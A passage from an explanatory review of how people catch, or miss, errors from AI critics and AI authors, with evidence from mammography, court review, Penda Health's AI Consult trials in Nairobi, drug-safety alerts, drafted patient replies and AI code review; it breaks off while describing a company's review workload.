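But errors vary widely around this average. Hovda and colleagues' system was much better at flagging cancers that radiologists had found than interval cancers. If it doesn't flag an image, the odds of a cancer that radiologists usually find fall by about four-fifths, while the odds of an interval cancer fall by only about a sixth. The lack of a flag is therefore least informative about the cancers radiologists most need help finding. A doctor who already suspects a particular fault should rarely dismiss it because a critic didn't mention it.

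### When the AI's marks are false

Taib and colleagues also included 14 mammograms of healthy women on which the AI had made false marks. Readers did better on these with the AI, with median specificity rising from 21% to 39%. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* quotes the researchers as advising vendors to concentrate on reducing missed cancers, since readers may dismiss false marks.

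Readers may have become less willing to recall anyone, rather than better at recognising false marks. In the AI round, they recalled 39% of women with unmarked cancers, down from 71%, and 61% of women with false marks, down from 79%. The AI round also always came second, so part of the change could be due to something other than the AI.

On one of the mammograms, from a healthy woman, the AI marked three places and gave them suspicion scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the 10 readers wrongly marked something for recall when they worked alone, but only two did with the AI. The low scores may have reassured them that the spots were harmless. If so, a low score on a real cancer could falsely reassure readers too.

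In other experiments, false marks from AI misled people. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on scans of blood vessels in the brain. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of the falsely marked cases as unremarkable when they worked without AI, but only 23% when they saw its marks. Very experienced readers gave that rating in 63% of readings either way.

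Setting the AI to mark more areas so that it misses fewer cancers is therefore not safe for every reader. It also takes more time. In Taib's study, readers spent a median of 25 seconds on images with no marks and 34 seconds on those with four or more. Alberdi and colleagues warn that false marks can create enough time pressure to stop people from finishing their own search.

### Harsh and lenient grades

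Radiologists might miss an AI's errors simply because mammograms are hard to read. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) removed that difficulty in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* They showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with five answers and a list stating whether each answer was correct. The exercise came with a suggested grade of 5 out of 10, which was always wrong. Some teachers saw an exercise with four correct answers, so the fair grade was 8 and the suggestion was harsh, while others saw one with a single correct answer, so the fair grade was 2 and the suggestion was lenient. The researchers randomly told teachers that the suggestion came from a colleague or from an AI, then asked them for their own grade.

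| Average distance from the fair grade | Labelled as a colleague's | Labelled as an AI's |
|---|---|---|
| Harsh suggestion | 1.38 points | 1.58 points |
| Lenient suggestion | 1.93 points | 1.81 points |

A teacher who left the harsh grade of 5 unchanged would have been 3 points too low. On average, teachers corrected only about half of that error or less, although they could work out the fair grade by counting. Most of this under-correction also occurred with a colleague's grade, so anchoring describes it better than automation bias. In the harsh case, the AI label added 0.2 points to the error, or 0.3 after adjustment for the teachers' backgrounds. The paper's headline figure of 22% comes from the adjusted estimate.

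The label made no significant difference in the lenient case. That estimate is imprecise, and its confidence interval includes an effect as large as the one for harsh grades. But when Goulas and colleagues analysed both cases together, the label's effect differed significantly between them.

Their explanation is that harshness makes an AI seem competent. This is hard to reconcile with the teachers' ratings, which put the AI's ability below a colleague's in both cases, though the gap was smaller when the grade was harsh. The teachers also gave these ratings after grading, so they might have been justifying what they had just done. As a group, they were slightly unwilling to let AI grade at all, but they still left its harsh grades too low.

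If the result extends beyond grading, it matters for AI critics, because flagging an error that isn't there also means judging the work too harshly. A writer might accept an unfair criticism from an AI that they would have disputed with a colleague. A single experiment on grades isn't enough to establish this, and the difference would probably be small.

### When correct advice outweighs wrong advice

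The mammography experiments used far more wrong AI output than a good system would produce. The AI was wrong on 28 of Taib's 60 cases. Including so many errors is a sensible way to measure how much harm each one does, but it can't show whether people are better off with the AI overall.

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi et al., 2026) tested an assistant that made errors at its natural rate. A court can issue a default judgment when the person being sued does not respond. In Los Angeles, court attorneys have about four minutes to check each debt case against more than a dozen legal requirements. The researchers audited 188 cases in which the court had granted a default judgment and found that 4% had defects that should have prevented the judgment entirely.

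Worledge and colleagues' assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, is an AI author. It states whether a case meets each requirement, explains why and quotes the relevant lines from the court files. A person then makes the decision. Worledge and colleagues trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and gave each 12 cases, with or without the assistant. Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate, averaged across the requirements, and took 26% less time.

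These students accepted some wrong recommendations on points that unaided students had judged correctly. But they caught most of the assistant's mistakes, and gained more from its correct recommendations than they lost from the wrong ones. They were also slightly more accurate than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements, which suggests that their checking helped, though the difference was not statistically significant.

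The assistant's benefit varied by type of defect. Where a creditor had asked for more than the original complaint allowed, the aided students found 17 of 18 defects and the unaided students found 11. For problems with the debtor's address, the aided students found 12 of 19 and the unaided students found 13. The students had up to 10 minutes per case, and court staff with four minutes might accept more of the assistant's recommendations without reading them.

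*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* reports a similar balance for people reading X-rays. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong. For students, the figures were 13.0 and 9.6. If these effects held for AIs of any quality, the feedback would raise average accuracy whenever the AI was right more than about 26% of the time, or 42% for students. A hospital would need a much better AI than that, because some of the errors the AI causes could be far more serious than the ones it prevents.

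Experiments on automation show this trade-off more generally. A presentation published by NASA summarises it as a rule that a higher degree of automation brings greater benefits when the system works and greater problems when it fails. An AI author does more of the task than an AI critic, so by this rule it would bring larger gains and larger losses.

### Remedies

Committing to an answer before seeing the AI's is one of the better-supported safeguards, although it can also make people reject correct advice. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* compared several ways of showing computer marks on mammograms. People who searched before seeing the marks, then confirmed or changed their answer, missed fewer cancers overall than people who saw the marks from the start, and raised no more false alarms. They also did better than people who could choose whether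 to look at the marks. The results did not support other researchers' concern that people would search carelessly if they knew the marks were coming. When the marks were correct, however, people who searched first missed 11% of cancers instead of 6%.

Milder attempts to make people stop and think have been less effective. In Skitka's second experiment, half of the students saw the word "Verify" next to every instruction from the aid, but the reminder had no significant effect on either kind of error. Committing first may work better because a form that asks for an answer before it shows the AI's is harder to ignore than a reminder.

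Explanations can make people more likely to miss errors. Worledge and colleagues cite several studies in which free-form explanations led people to follow more wrong recommendations, and another showing that a language model's explanation may not match how it reached its answer. A fluent argument can persuade people even when the answer is wrong. Explanations that help people check the answer have done better, which is why the court assistant quotes the files. A student can compare a quoted payment date with the original in a few seconds. But Worledge and colleagues did not test a version without quotations, so we don't know how much of the benefit came from the quotations.

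Bernstein and colleagues tested a simpler aid of this kind, a box around the suspicious area. Five radiologists judged 90 chest X-rays for possible lung cancer in four sessions, with made-up AI results in the last three. For the four cancers that these results labeled normal, the estimated miss rate was 2.7% without AI, 33% with AI results but no boxes, and 20.7% when the X-rays labeled abnormal had boxes. The improvement with boxes is odd because none of those four cancers had one. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that boxes on other images left the radiologists more attention for these. But the session with boxes was always last, so practice could also explain the improvement, and each rate is based on only 20 readings.

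RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release about the Dratsch experiment, lists showing the AI's confidence as one safeguard. Taib's readers had a score for each mark, and their sensitivity on unmarked cancers still fell by 32 points. The scores couldn't help with those cancers because the system showed only areas that scored at least 10, so a cancer that scored 9 looked the same to the reader as one that scored 0. The wording around the marks may matter too. *The message matters* cites earlier findings that the way computer marks are presented affects how many cancers people detect.

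Training has had mixed results. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. In Skitka's second experiment, students who learned about omission and commission errors beforehand followed 2.6 of the six wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.8 after ordinary training. Telling students that they must verify every instruction did not significantly help. None of the training reduced omission errors, probably because people have no instruction to check when the aid fails to announce an event.

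General warnings may also cause people to reject good advice. *The harsh verdict gets a pass*, a training module about the Goulas experiment, describes a trial by Puppart and Aru in which a short course on AI did not significantly reduce over-reliance but led students to ignore correct recommendations more often. Training about a system's particular weaknesses may work better. Sossavi's radiologists read a summary of this kind, but that experiment had no comparison group without the summary.

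Whether holding people accountable helps them catch errors depends on what they expect to answer for. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested accountability on pilots in simulated flights. Pilots the researchers held accountable did no better than the others. Pilots who said they felt accountable, regardless of group, checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but they may simply have been more careful to begin with.

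Bernstein and colleagues found that accountability can make radiologists more likely to follow an AI's errors. Before some sessions, they told radiologists that the AI's results would stay in the patient's file, and before another, that the results would be deleted. When the AI wrongly called a healthy patient's X-ray abnormal, radiologists asked for an unnecessary scan in 86% of cases if the result would stay on file and 80.5% if it would not. They also missed more of the cancers that the AI had called normal when the results would stay on file, though that difference could be due to chance. Bernstein and colleagues think the radiologists saw agreeing with the AI as legally safer. A radiologist who wrongly overrules a recorded AI result is easier to blame than one who wrongly follows it.

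## Warnings and drafts in clinical work

In most of the experiments on missed errors, researchers chose or altered the cases. Clinics also use both arrangements in ordinary work. Software warns clinicians about their own decisions, and language models draft messages and notes for clinicians to check.

### AI Consult in Nairobi

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of academic training and a one-year internship. Penda's AI Consult, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, is a critic. The officer takes the history, orders tests, makes the diagnosis and prescribes. Each time the officer moves on from one of the main fields in the electronic record, the model checks what the officer has written so far and grades it:

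- Green means no concerns and appears as a tick.
- Yellow means moderate concerns and appears as a bell that the officer can open or ignore.
- Red means a safety-critical problem and appears as a pop-up that the officer must acknowledge before continuing.

The officer can keep the original plan whatever the grade.

Penda had to experiment with the timing of the feedback. In an earlier version, clinicians had to press a button to get it, and they did so in only about 60% of visits. The developers then tried running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then, clinicians had often explained the plan to the patient and were uncomfortable taking it back. The developers also had to loosen the threshold for red alerts, because the original threshold required more medical history than Penda's clinicians could realistically record.

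Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared clinicians with and without the tool at 15 clinics. Penda randomly gave half the clinicians at each clinic access to it. From late January to mid-April 2025, the 57 clinicians with access handled 20,589 of the visits in the study, and the 49 without it handled 18,990. A panel of 108 physicians then rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which group they came from. A score of 1 or 2 out of 5 counted as an error. The main results cover the last seven weeks:

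| Type of error | Relative reduction with AI Consult | 95% confidence interval | Visits per error avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 32% | 22% to 41% | 11 |
| Choice of tests | 10% | 1% to 19% | 28 |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 7% to 24% | 18 |
| Treatment | 13% | 7% to 18% | 14 |

These figures imply that treatment errors fell from about 57% of visits to 49%, and diagnostic errors from about 35% to 29%. The model did not flag some of the remaining errors. The physicians found an error in 34% of the treatments and 21% of the diagnoses that ended with a green tick. Errors were less likely when there was a tick, but a clinician who took it as approval would often have been wrong.

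The improvement also took time, because clinicians at first ignored many warnings. Korom and colleagues tracked the share of visits "left in red", meaning that the model's last check of at least one part of the visit was still red. The model also ran silently for clinicians without access, so the researchers could calculate the same share for them. At the start, the share was 35% to 40% in both groups, so showing clinicians the warnings had made little difference.

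Penda then began what it called active deployment. Colleagues coached clinicians individually, and managers told each clinician how their left-in-red rate compared with everyone else's. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the others. The reduction in treatment errors was 4% in the first month, which could be due to chance, and 13% afterwards. Coaching probably explains much of the improvement, but the developers had also made the tool faster and improved its prompts during the first month.

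A clinician can clear a red alert by changing the treatment or by writing a fuller note. By the end of the study, the typical note was about 600 characters with AI Consult and 490 without it. The physicians who rated the visits saw only the notes, so some of the measured improvement could reflect better record-keeping. Two physicians who rated the same visit agreed only modestly more often than chance on whether it contained an error. Random disagreement would tend to hide a real difference between the groups rather than create a false one.

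The median visit took 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it. At 14 visits per treatment error avoided, clinicians spent roughly 48 extra minutes to avoid each treatment error, though the tool also prevented other kinds of error in that time. Clinicians also seem to have learned from the warnings. The share of visits in which the model's first check of at least one part was red fell from 45% to 35% in the group with access, and did not fall in the other group.

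Staff filed 12 patient safety reports during the study, and Penda's reviewers found no case in which the model's advice had caused harm. In three cases, clinicians had the tool but did not see or follow warnings that could have prevented or reduced the harm. In one of these, an infant with low oxygen levels died early in the roll-out, when red alerts did not always appear on the screen. The model missed the problem in three other cases, one of which involved a drug that is unsafe in early pregnancy. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

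### The randomised trial

A trial focused on patients' outcomes followed almost immediately. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency or higher-level care, and suffering harm such as a missed diagnosis.

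Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval runs from 45% lower to 8% higher. The raw and adjusted results differ in direction, and neither is strong evidence of an effect. Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, a large effect to expect from a warning system. They estimate that the true effect is between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients.

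AI Consult improved the notes. Six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds of a better rating for the diagnosis or treatment plan were about 1.7 times as high with the tool. But clinicians could copy the model's suggestions into the record. Where they did, the AI was the author of that part of the note, so the quality of that part is weaker evidence of the clinician's own reasoning.

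The physicians also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. They judged the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 cases, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. Clinicians followed it fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The physicians considered the clinicians' response unjustified in 716 cases. Unlike the earlier roll-out, the trial did not add incentives to follow the alerts.

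Clinicians' weak response to correct flags may be one reason outcomes did not improve, but there are others. Most patients in primary care recover within two weeks even after imperfect treatment. Some clinicians in the control group may also have used AI Consult during the earlier roll-out, which ended four days before the trial began, and kept what they had learned. Michigan Public (2026) reports that Njeri, a clinical officer, credits the tool with helping her detect an infant's heart defect, which a specialist confirmed. Individual successes like this can't settle whether the tool improves outcomes, but a trial with 2% failure rates could easily miss a few of them.

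Clinicians also err by following the tool's bad advice. Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, had physicians review 1,469 records from the same clinics between July and September 2024, before Penda introduced the background version. The model had made actively harmful recommendations in 115 cases, and 67 of these recommendations appeared in the final notes. In 118 cases, clinicians fully removed a risk that had been in their original notes. They therefore removed fewer than two risks for each harmful recommendation that reached the final notes, close to the ratio of gains to losses in Friedman's study of diagnostic software.

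Penda's own audit of the earlier version had found no unsafe advice in 99 outputs. If 7.8% of outputs were harmful, as in the larger review, the chance of finding none in a sample that size would be less than one in a thousand. Either the tool had changed or, more likely, the two reviews had different standards for what counts as harmful. It would be unwise to rely on any single figure for how often an AI critic gives dangerous advice.

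### Drug-safety alerts

Hospitals have used simpler automated critics for decades. When a doctor orders a drug, prescribing software checks it against the patient's allergies, other drugs and kidney function, and shows an alert if it finds a conflict. The doctor can change the order or override the alert.

Doctors override most alerts from computerized order entry systems. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies with override rates between 46% and 96%. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) gives an average override rate of 80% for alerts about interactions between two drugs.

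The usual explanation is alert fatigue, which Ray and Wilson (2026) define as dismissing alerts because there are too many or too many are irrelevant. They add that researchers rarely specify how to tell whether it is present. A high override rate doesn't prove alert fatigue, because a doctor who carefully considers 100 alerts and finds 80 irrelevant has the same rate as one who dismisses 80 without reading them.

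Researchers have therefore asked pharmacists and physicians to judge whether the overrides were justified. In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, at least 63% of overrides of allergy alerts were judged appropriate, and in some studies nearly all of them were. Patients' records often list an allergy to a drug they have since taken safely. Alerts about duplicate prescriptions also tended to be wrong. Poly and colleagues suggest revising these two kinds of alert first, since they take up clinicians' attention without preventing much harm.

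Interaction alerts are harder to assess, and estimates of the share of appropriate overrides range from 0% to 95%. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 24,849 interaction alerts from 2009 to 2011 in primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals. The practices had already removed many unimportant alerts, and prescribers accepted 40% of the rest. Reviewers took 496 overrides from the 62 prescribers who overrode alerts most often and judged 68% appropriate. The other 158 overrides exposed patients to risks such as sharp falls in blood pressure, heart damage and serotonin syndrome, a dangerous excess of the chemical messenger serotonin. Another study in Poly's review covered the same three years and had almost the same override rate for interaction alerts, but its reviewers judged only 12% of the overrides appropriate. The results evidently depend heavily on which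 cases are reviewed and which criteria are used.

The reason a doctor gives for overriding a warning is also little help in judging whether the override was justified. One of the most common reasons is "will monitor", which justifies the override only if someone then monitors the patient. Five studies in Poly's review looked at harm after inappropriate overrides, and all five found an increase in adverse drug events.

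Researchers have not shown that drug interaction alerts make patients safer overall. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* (Holbrook, Silva and colleagues, 2025) combined eight studies with 43,413 patients. Alerts roughly doubled the odds that prescribers would change what they did. The odds of the adverse interactions that the alerts targeted were 14% lower, but the confidence interval runs from 44% lower to 34% higher, so alerts may prevent a good deal of harm or none.

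Clinicians responded better to AI Consult than to these older alerts, following its red alerts at least partly in 77% of cases. The comparison somewhat overstates the difference, because an AI Consult alert can contain several suggestions, while an interaction alert usually concerns a single order. The alerts differ more in quality. Clinicians were often right to ignore the older alerts, but the reviewers in the Nairobi trial thought that ignoring a red alert was usually wrong. Dismissing an alert does more harm when the alerts are better, so a hospital that replaces its alerts with a language model also has to persuade staff to start reading them again.

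### Drafted replies to patients

Drafting replies to patients' messages is the best-studied use of AI as author in clinical work. Many US health systems let patients write to their doctors through an online portal, and the number of messages has grown faster than the time doctors have to answer them. A language model reads the message and parts of the patient's record, then drafts a reply. The clinician can edit the draft and send it, or write a new reply.

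Biro and colleagues tested how well doctors check such drafts in a 2025 simulation, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes. They gave 20 practising primary care doctors 18 drafts to review and edit, four of which contained a significant error:

- a misspelt drug name
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
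- a reply about stomach viruses to the parent of a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes

At least 65% of the 20 doctors missed each of the four errors, and 35% to 45% sent the faulty drafts unedited. Only one doctor caught all four errors, and five noticed the problem with the reply about the child.

These figures also imply that at least 20% of the doctors edited the draft but left the error in, since at least 65% missed an error and at most 45% sent the draft unchanged. These doctors may have softened the tone or cut a sentence while accepting the medical content. A clinic that counts edits to tell whether its doctors are checking drafts would count them as careful even though they missed the error.

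After the exercise, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use. Their trust had some basis, since 14 of the 18 drafts had no significant error. But Medical Economics describes no comparison group of doctors writing their own replies, so we don't know how many would have missed the ketoacidosis without a draft, perhaps by mistaking it for a stomach bug while skimming a crowded inbox.

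Doctors in real clinics use drafts much less readily. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covered 23 studies. In several studies run in live record systems, clinicians used 12% to 20% of the drafts, though one rate later rose to 36%. Clinicians in one of these systems sent only 2.6% of the drafts with little or no editing. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found a similar rate of use, 19.4%, among 75 professionals at a New York health system.

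The gap between the simulation and live use has at least two explanations. Biro's doctors were asked to review drafts, while a doctor at work can ignore a draft and type two lines. The simulated drafts may also have suited the messages better. Low use gives patients some protection, since a discarded draft can't harm anyone. But doctors probably discard drafts that are long, vague or off the point, and they may keep a fluent draft with a serious omission.

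In a study by Chen and colleagues, which Hu and colleagues include, cancer doctors judged that about 7% of GPT-4's draft replies to 100 invented patient messages posed a risk of severe harm or death if sent unedited. According to Mass General Brigham, the hospital group whose researchers ran the study, 58% were acceptable without changes. The drafts gave patients more education than the doctors' own replies but less direct instruction on what to do, which matters when a patient needs to go to hospital immediately. With AI assistance, the doctors' replies became longer and more alike. GPT-4 is now an old model. Current models probably make fewer such errors, but that would also give doctors less practice at finding them.

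The time saved is small and uncertain. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports a saving of about 20 seconds per reply when clinicians used a draft. If they use one draft in five, spending 5 seconds on each of the four they discard would cancel the gain. The New York system drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that were never answered, so clinicians had more to look through. In one study that Hu and colleagues review, doctors with access to drafts spent longer reading, took as long as before to reply, and sent longer messages. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a large study in which physicians had to do more editing because the drafts contained errors and unnecessary detail.

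Clinicians often like the drafts anyway. In another study in the review, clinicians reported a lower workload and less exhaustion, though they spent just as much time. Starting from a draft may be less tiring than starting from a blank reply. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found the same pattern across live pilots. Few clinicians used the drafts and nearly all drafts needed edits, but many clinicians still felt that the burden had eased.

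### Visit notes, discharge summaries and radiology reports

Language models also draft documents for the patient's record. Agweyu and colleagues cite a small randomised pilot trial in Japan, by Takayama and others, in which a model wrote visit notes and a clinician checked them. These notes were better than notes clinicians wrote alone, with no loss of accuracy or efficiency. However, a pilot trial provides little evidence about rare errors, and a rating of overall quality can hide them, since a well-organised note may contain an invented symptom.

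How well a clinician can check a document depends on what they already know about the case. A doctor who has just seen the patient can compare a drafted visit note with memory, and would probably notice if the draft included a symptom that nobody mentioned. Omissions are harder to spot, because nothing on the page reminds the doctor of them. Memory also fades, so a doctor who signs 20 notes at the end of the day checks them less reliably than one who signs each note before seeing the next patient.

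A discharge summary may cover two weeks of care by a dozen people. The doctor who signs it may have met the patient only that morning, and checking whether someone stopped a drug on day four means searching the record. The evidence for a drafted radiology report is all in the images, but a radiologist who reads the draft first has the same problem as the mammogram readers who saw the AI's marks before forming a view. Time saved is therefore an ambiguous measure for all three documents, because a doctor can save time by typing less or by no longer looking at the evidence. Only an audit against the original record or images can show which happened.

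### Why the results are hard to compare

A hospital choosing between warnings and drafts can't directly compare the Nairobi results with Biro's. No study in this section gave clinicians the same cases in both arrangements, as the Everett trial did for diagnosis. The warnings concerned diagnosis and treatment during a visit, while the drafts were messages, many about routine matters.

The definitions of harm differ even more. Korom's reviewers judged that more than half of the visits without AI Consult contained a treatment error, yet in the later trial at almost the same clinics, treatment failed for 2% of patients. In the first study, missing advice about follow-up could count as an error. Chen's doctors, by contrast, counted drafts that could kill or severely injure someone. The 13% reduction in treatment errors is therefore not comparable to the 7% rate of such drafts.

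The studies also measure different things. An override rate is a share of warnings, so it leaves out every error the software failed to flag. The 65% in Biro's simulation is a share of faulty drafts, so it doesn't show how often drafts are faulty. The 20% in the live studies is a share of all drafts. To compare the two arrangements, a hospital would need to know how many harmful errors reach patients per 1,000 visits or messages.

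Combining the draft studies gives a rough idea of how much the unit matters. If 7% of 1,000 drafts are dangerous, and clinicians use 20% of drafts regardless of quality and miss the danger in 65% of the dangerous ones they use, about nine dangerous replies reach patients. If they used every draft, about 45 would. These rates come from different models, specialties and settings, so the answer could be far off. A decision would also require knowing how many dangerous replies the same clinicians would have written themselves, which these studies don't show. The AI Consult studies are stronger here because they had a control group without the tool.

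### One missed interaction in both workflows

Suppose a patient with back pain takes the antidepressant sertraline, which can cause serotonin syndrome when combined with the painkiller tramadol. In the first workflow, the patient visits the doctor, who forgets about the sertraline and prescribes tramadol. In the second, the patient writes to ask whether it is safe to take tramadol left over from an old injury, and the AI drafts a reply saying that it is.

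| Chance to stop the error | Doctor prescribes, software checks | AI drafts, doctor checks |
|---|---|---|
| Before anyone commits | The doctor asks about other drugs or reads the list | The model receives the drug list and uses it |
| At the check | The software compares the order with the list | The doctor reads the draft and may open the list |
| After the check | The doctor changes the order or overrides the alert | The doctor corrects the reply or sends it |
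| Before the patient takes the drug | A pharmacist checks the prescription | Nobody, since the patient already has the tablets |

Both workflows depend on the drug list. If another clinic prescribed the sertraline and nobody recorded it, neither the software nor the model can detect the conflict. During a visit, the doctor can ask what else the patient takes. A doctor answering a message would have to write back and wait, and has little reason to do that when the draft sounds confident.

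The evidence above allows a rough comparison of warnings and drafts. In the Harvard-affiliated practices, prescribers accepted 40 of every 100 interaction alerts and wrongly overrode about 19. If all the alerts they accepted were correct, they acted on about 68% of the correct ones. Suppose 100 doctors make the tramadol mistake, the list includes sertraline for 90 of the patients, and the software flags all 90. At that rate, the doctors correct about 61 of the prescriptions, and 39 errors remain before the pharmacist's check. Doctors who check drafts no better than those in Biro's simulation would catch the same mistake in at most 35 of 100 drafts, leaving at least 65 errors.

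On these figures, the drafts would match the warnings only if the AI made this mistake at most 60% as often as doctors do. A good model with access to the drug list might well manage that, since checking two drugs against a list is easy for software. But the true break-even point could be quite different, because the 68% comes partly from the prescribers who overrode alerts most often, and none of the four errors in the simulation was a drug interaction.

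The absence of a pharmacist may matter more than either catch rate. Drug-safety software normally runs when a doctor enters an order, so it would not normally check a drug mentioned only in a message. If the doctor had responded by prescribing new tablets, either the software alert or the pharmacist could have caught the error. A clinic could run the same interaction check on any drug named in a draft and show the doctor any conflict before the reply goes out.

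## AI reviewing code and people reviewing AI code

Programming has unusually good records for comparing the two arrangements, because developers check each other's work in writing. A team keeps its program in a shared *repository*. A developer who wants to fix a bug edits a separate copy and opens a *pull request*, a proposal to add the edits to the shared version. Another developer, the reviewer, reads the changed lines and comments on them, for example to point out that the program will crash if a list is empty. The first developer revises or defends the change, the reviewer approves it, and someone merges it into the shared version.

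Most large projects also have automated *tests*. A test runs part of the program on a known input and compares the result with the correct answer. If a change breaks something that a test covers, the test fails even if the reviewer missed the problem.

An AI critic reads a person's pull request and leaves comments. An AI author is usually a *coding agent*, a language model that can edit files and run commands. A person reviews the code it writes. Many teams now use AI both to write and to review the same change.

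### How often developers act on AI comments

Published estimates of how often developers act on an AI reviewer's comments range from 17% to 74%, partly because researchers count different things. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) analysed 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects and counted the suggestions that ended up in the code. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025), a report by OpenAI staff on the company's own reviewer, counted comments that led the developer to change the code. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) mostly relied on whether a person had marked the discussion as resolved. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) cites another resolution rate, from the company Beko.

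| AI reviewer | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Various, in 300 open-source projects | Suggestion adopted into the code | 16.6% |
| OpenAI's own | Developer changed the code | 52.7% |
| Three products, in 341 Python projects | Discussion marked resolved, or developer replied that it was fixed | 71% |
| One used at Beko | Comment resolved | 73.8% |

A developer can mark a discussion as resolved without changing anything, so the last two rows are weak evidence of how many faults got fixed. The first row is easier to interpret because Zhong and colleagues also report the adoption rate for human reviewers' suggestions, which was 56.5%. But developers can reject correct suggestions and adopt wrong ones. Adopted AI suggestions also increased the code's length and complexity more than adopted human suggestions did.

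Cynthia and colleagues read 470 discussions of unresolved comments to find out why developers had not acted. The most common reasons were that the AI was wrong or that the developer had written the code that way on purpose. However, developers had replied to only about 7% of the unresolved comments, so we don't know what they thought of the rest. Sun, Kuang and colleagues (2025) studied 16 tools in *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* and found that comments were more likely to lead to changes when they were short, when they included a snippet of code, and when a developer had asked for them.

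Direct measurements of false flags vary even more. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) cites one industrial system in which about 75% of comments were correct, and a benchmark on which tools tuned to find most bugs were right only about 5% of the time. The 5% figure may be too low, because the benchmark scores comments against known bugs and could count a comment about another real fault as false.

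OpenAI chose to let its reviewer miss some bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a noisy tool. According to Trębacz and colleagues, a comment is worth showing when this quantity is positive:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking the comment − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a correct comment saves an hour, checking any comment takes 5 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 10 minutes. The comment is then worth showing if it has at least a 21% chance of being correct. Fixing a typo in someone's private notes saves almost no time, so even a correct comment about it is a nuisance.

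OpenAI also reports that over 80% of reactions to the comments are positive and that fewer merged changes now need a bug fix. The company is describing its own product, and without a comparison group, the drop in fixes could have other causes. Trębacz and colleagues themselves warn that teams could start treating a review with no comments as a guarantee.

### What AI reviewers find, and what they do to human reviewers

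Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, tested how many real bugs AI reviewers catch. They searched the history of 98 open-source projects for bugs that people had found and fixed, and traced each one back to the pull request that introduced it. They then gave AI agents 1,000 of these pull requests to review, without mentioning that there was a bug.

The best agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, identified the bug in its top five comments 71.9% of the time. An agent running on a model released about five months earlier did so 47.7% of the time. The 71.9% is the average of the best agent's rates on two groups of bugs, 79.6% for those that human reviewers had caught before the change was merged and 64.2% for those that people discovered only afterwards.

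The lower number matters more for a critic, since these bugs had already got past whatever review the project did. It is much higher than the 19% of interval cancers that Hovda and colleagues' system flagged, though somebody eventually found every bug here. The test doesn't penalise false comments. On 800 pull requests from a large company's private code, scores fell by up to 25.5%, partly because more of those bugs depended on code outside the change.

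An AI that finds bugs in a benchmark doesn't necessarily help human reviewers do better. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled study in which expert developers reviewed code with an AI-written review available. They found more minor problems but no additional serious ones, and saved no time. The AI's comments drew their attention to the places it mentioned, much as marks on a mammogram do.

An AI reviewer often comments on a pull request within minutes, before any colleague has opened it. It is a critic of the developer's code, but its comments may anchor the human reviewer's judgment unless the team hides them until that reviewer has finished.

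### A company that doubled its output

The best evidence on AI as author comes from a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21 a month to 44, and by the end about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written changes. AI may not account for all of the increase. The paper's main estimate is that AI raised a developer's output by a factor of about 1.5.

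There were more developers and each produced more, so the total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold.

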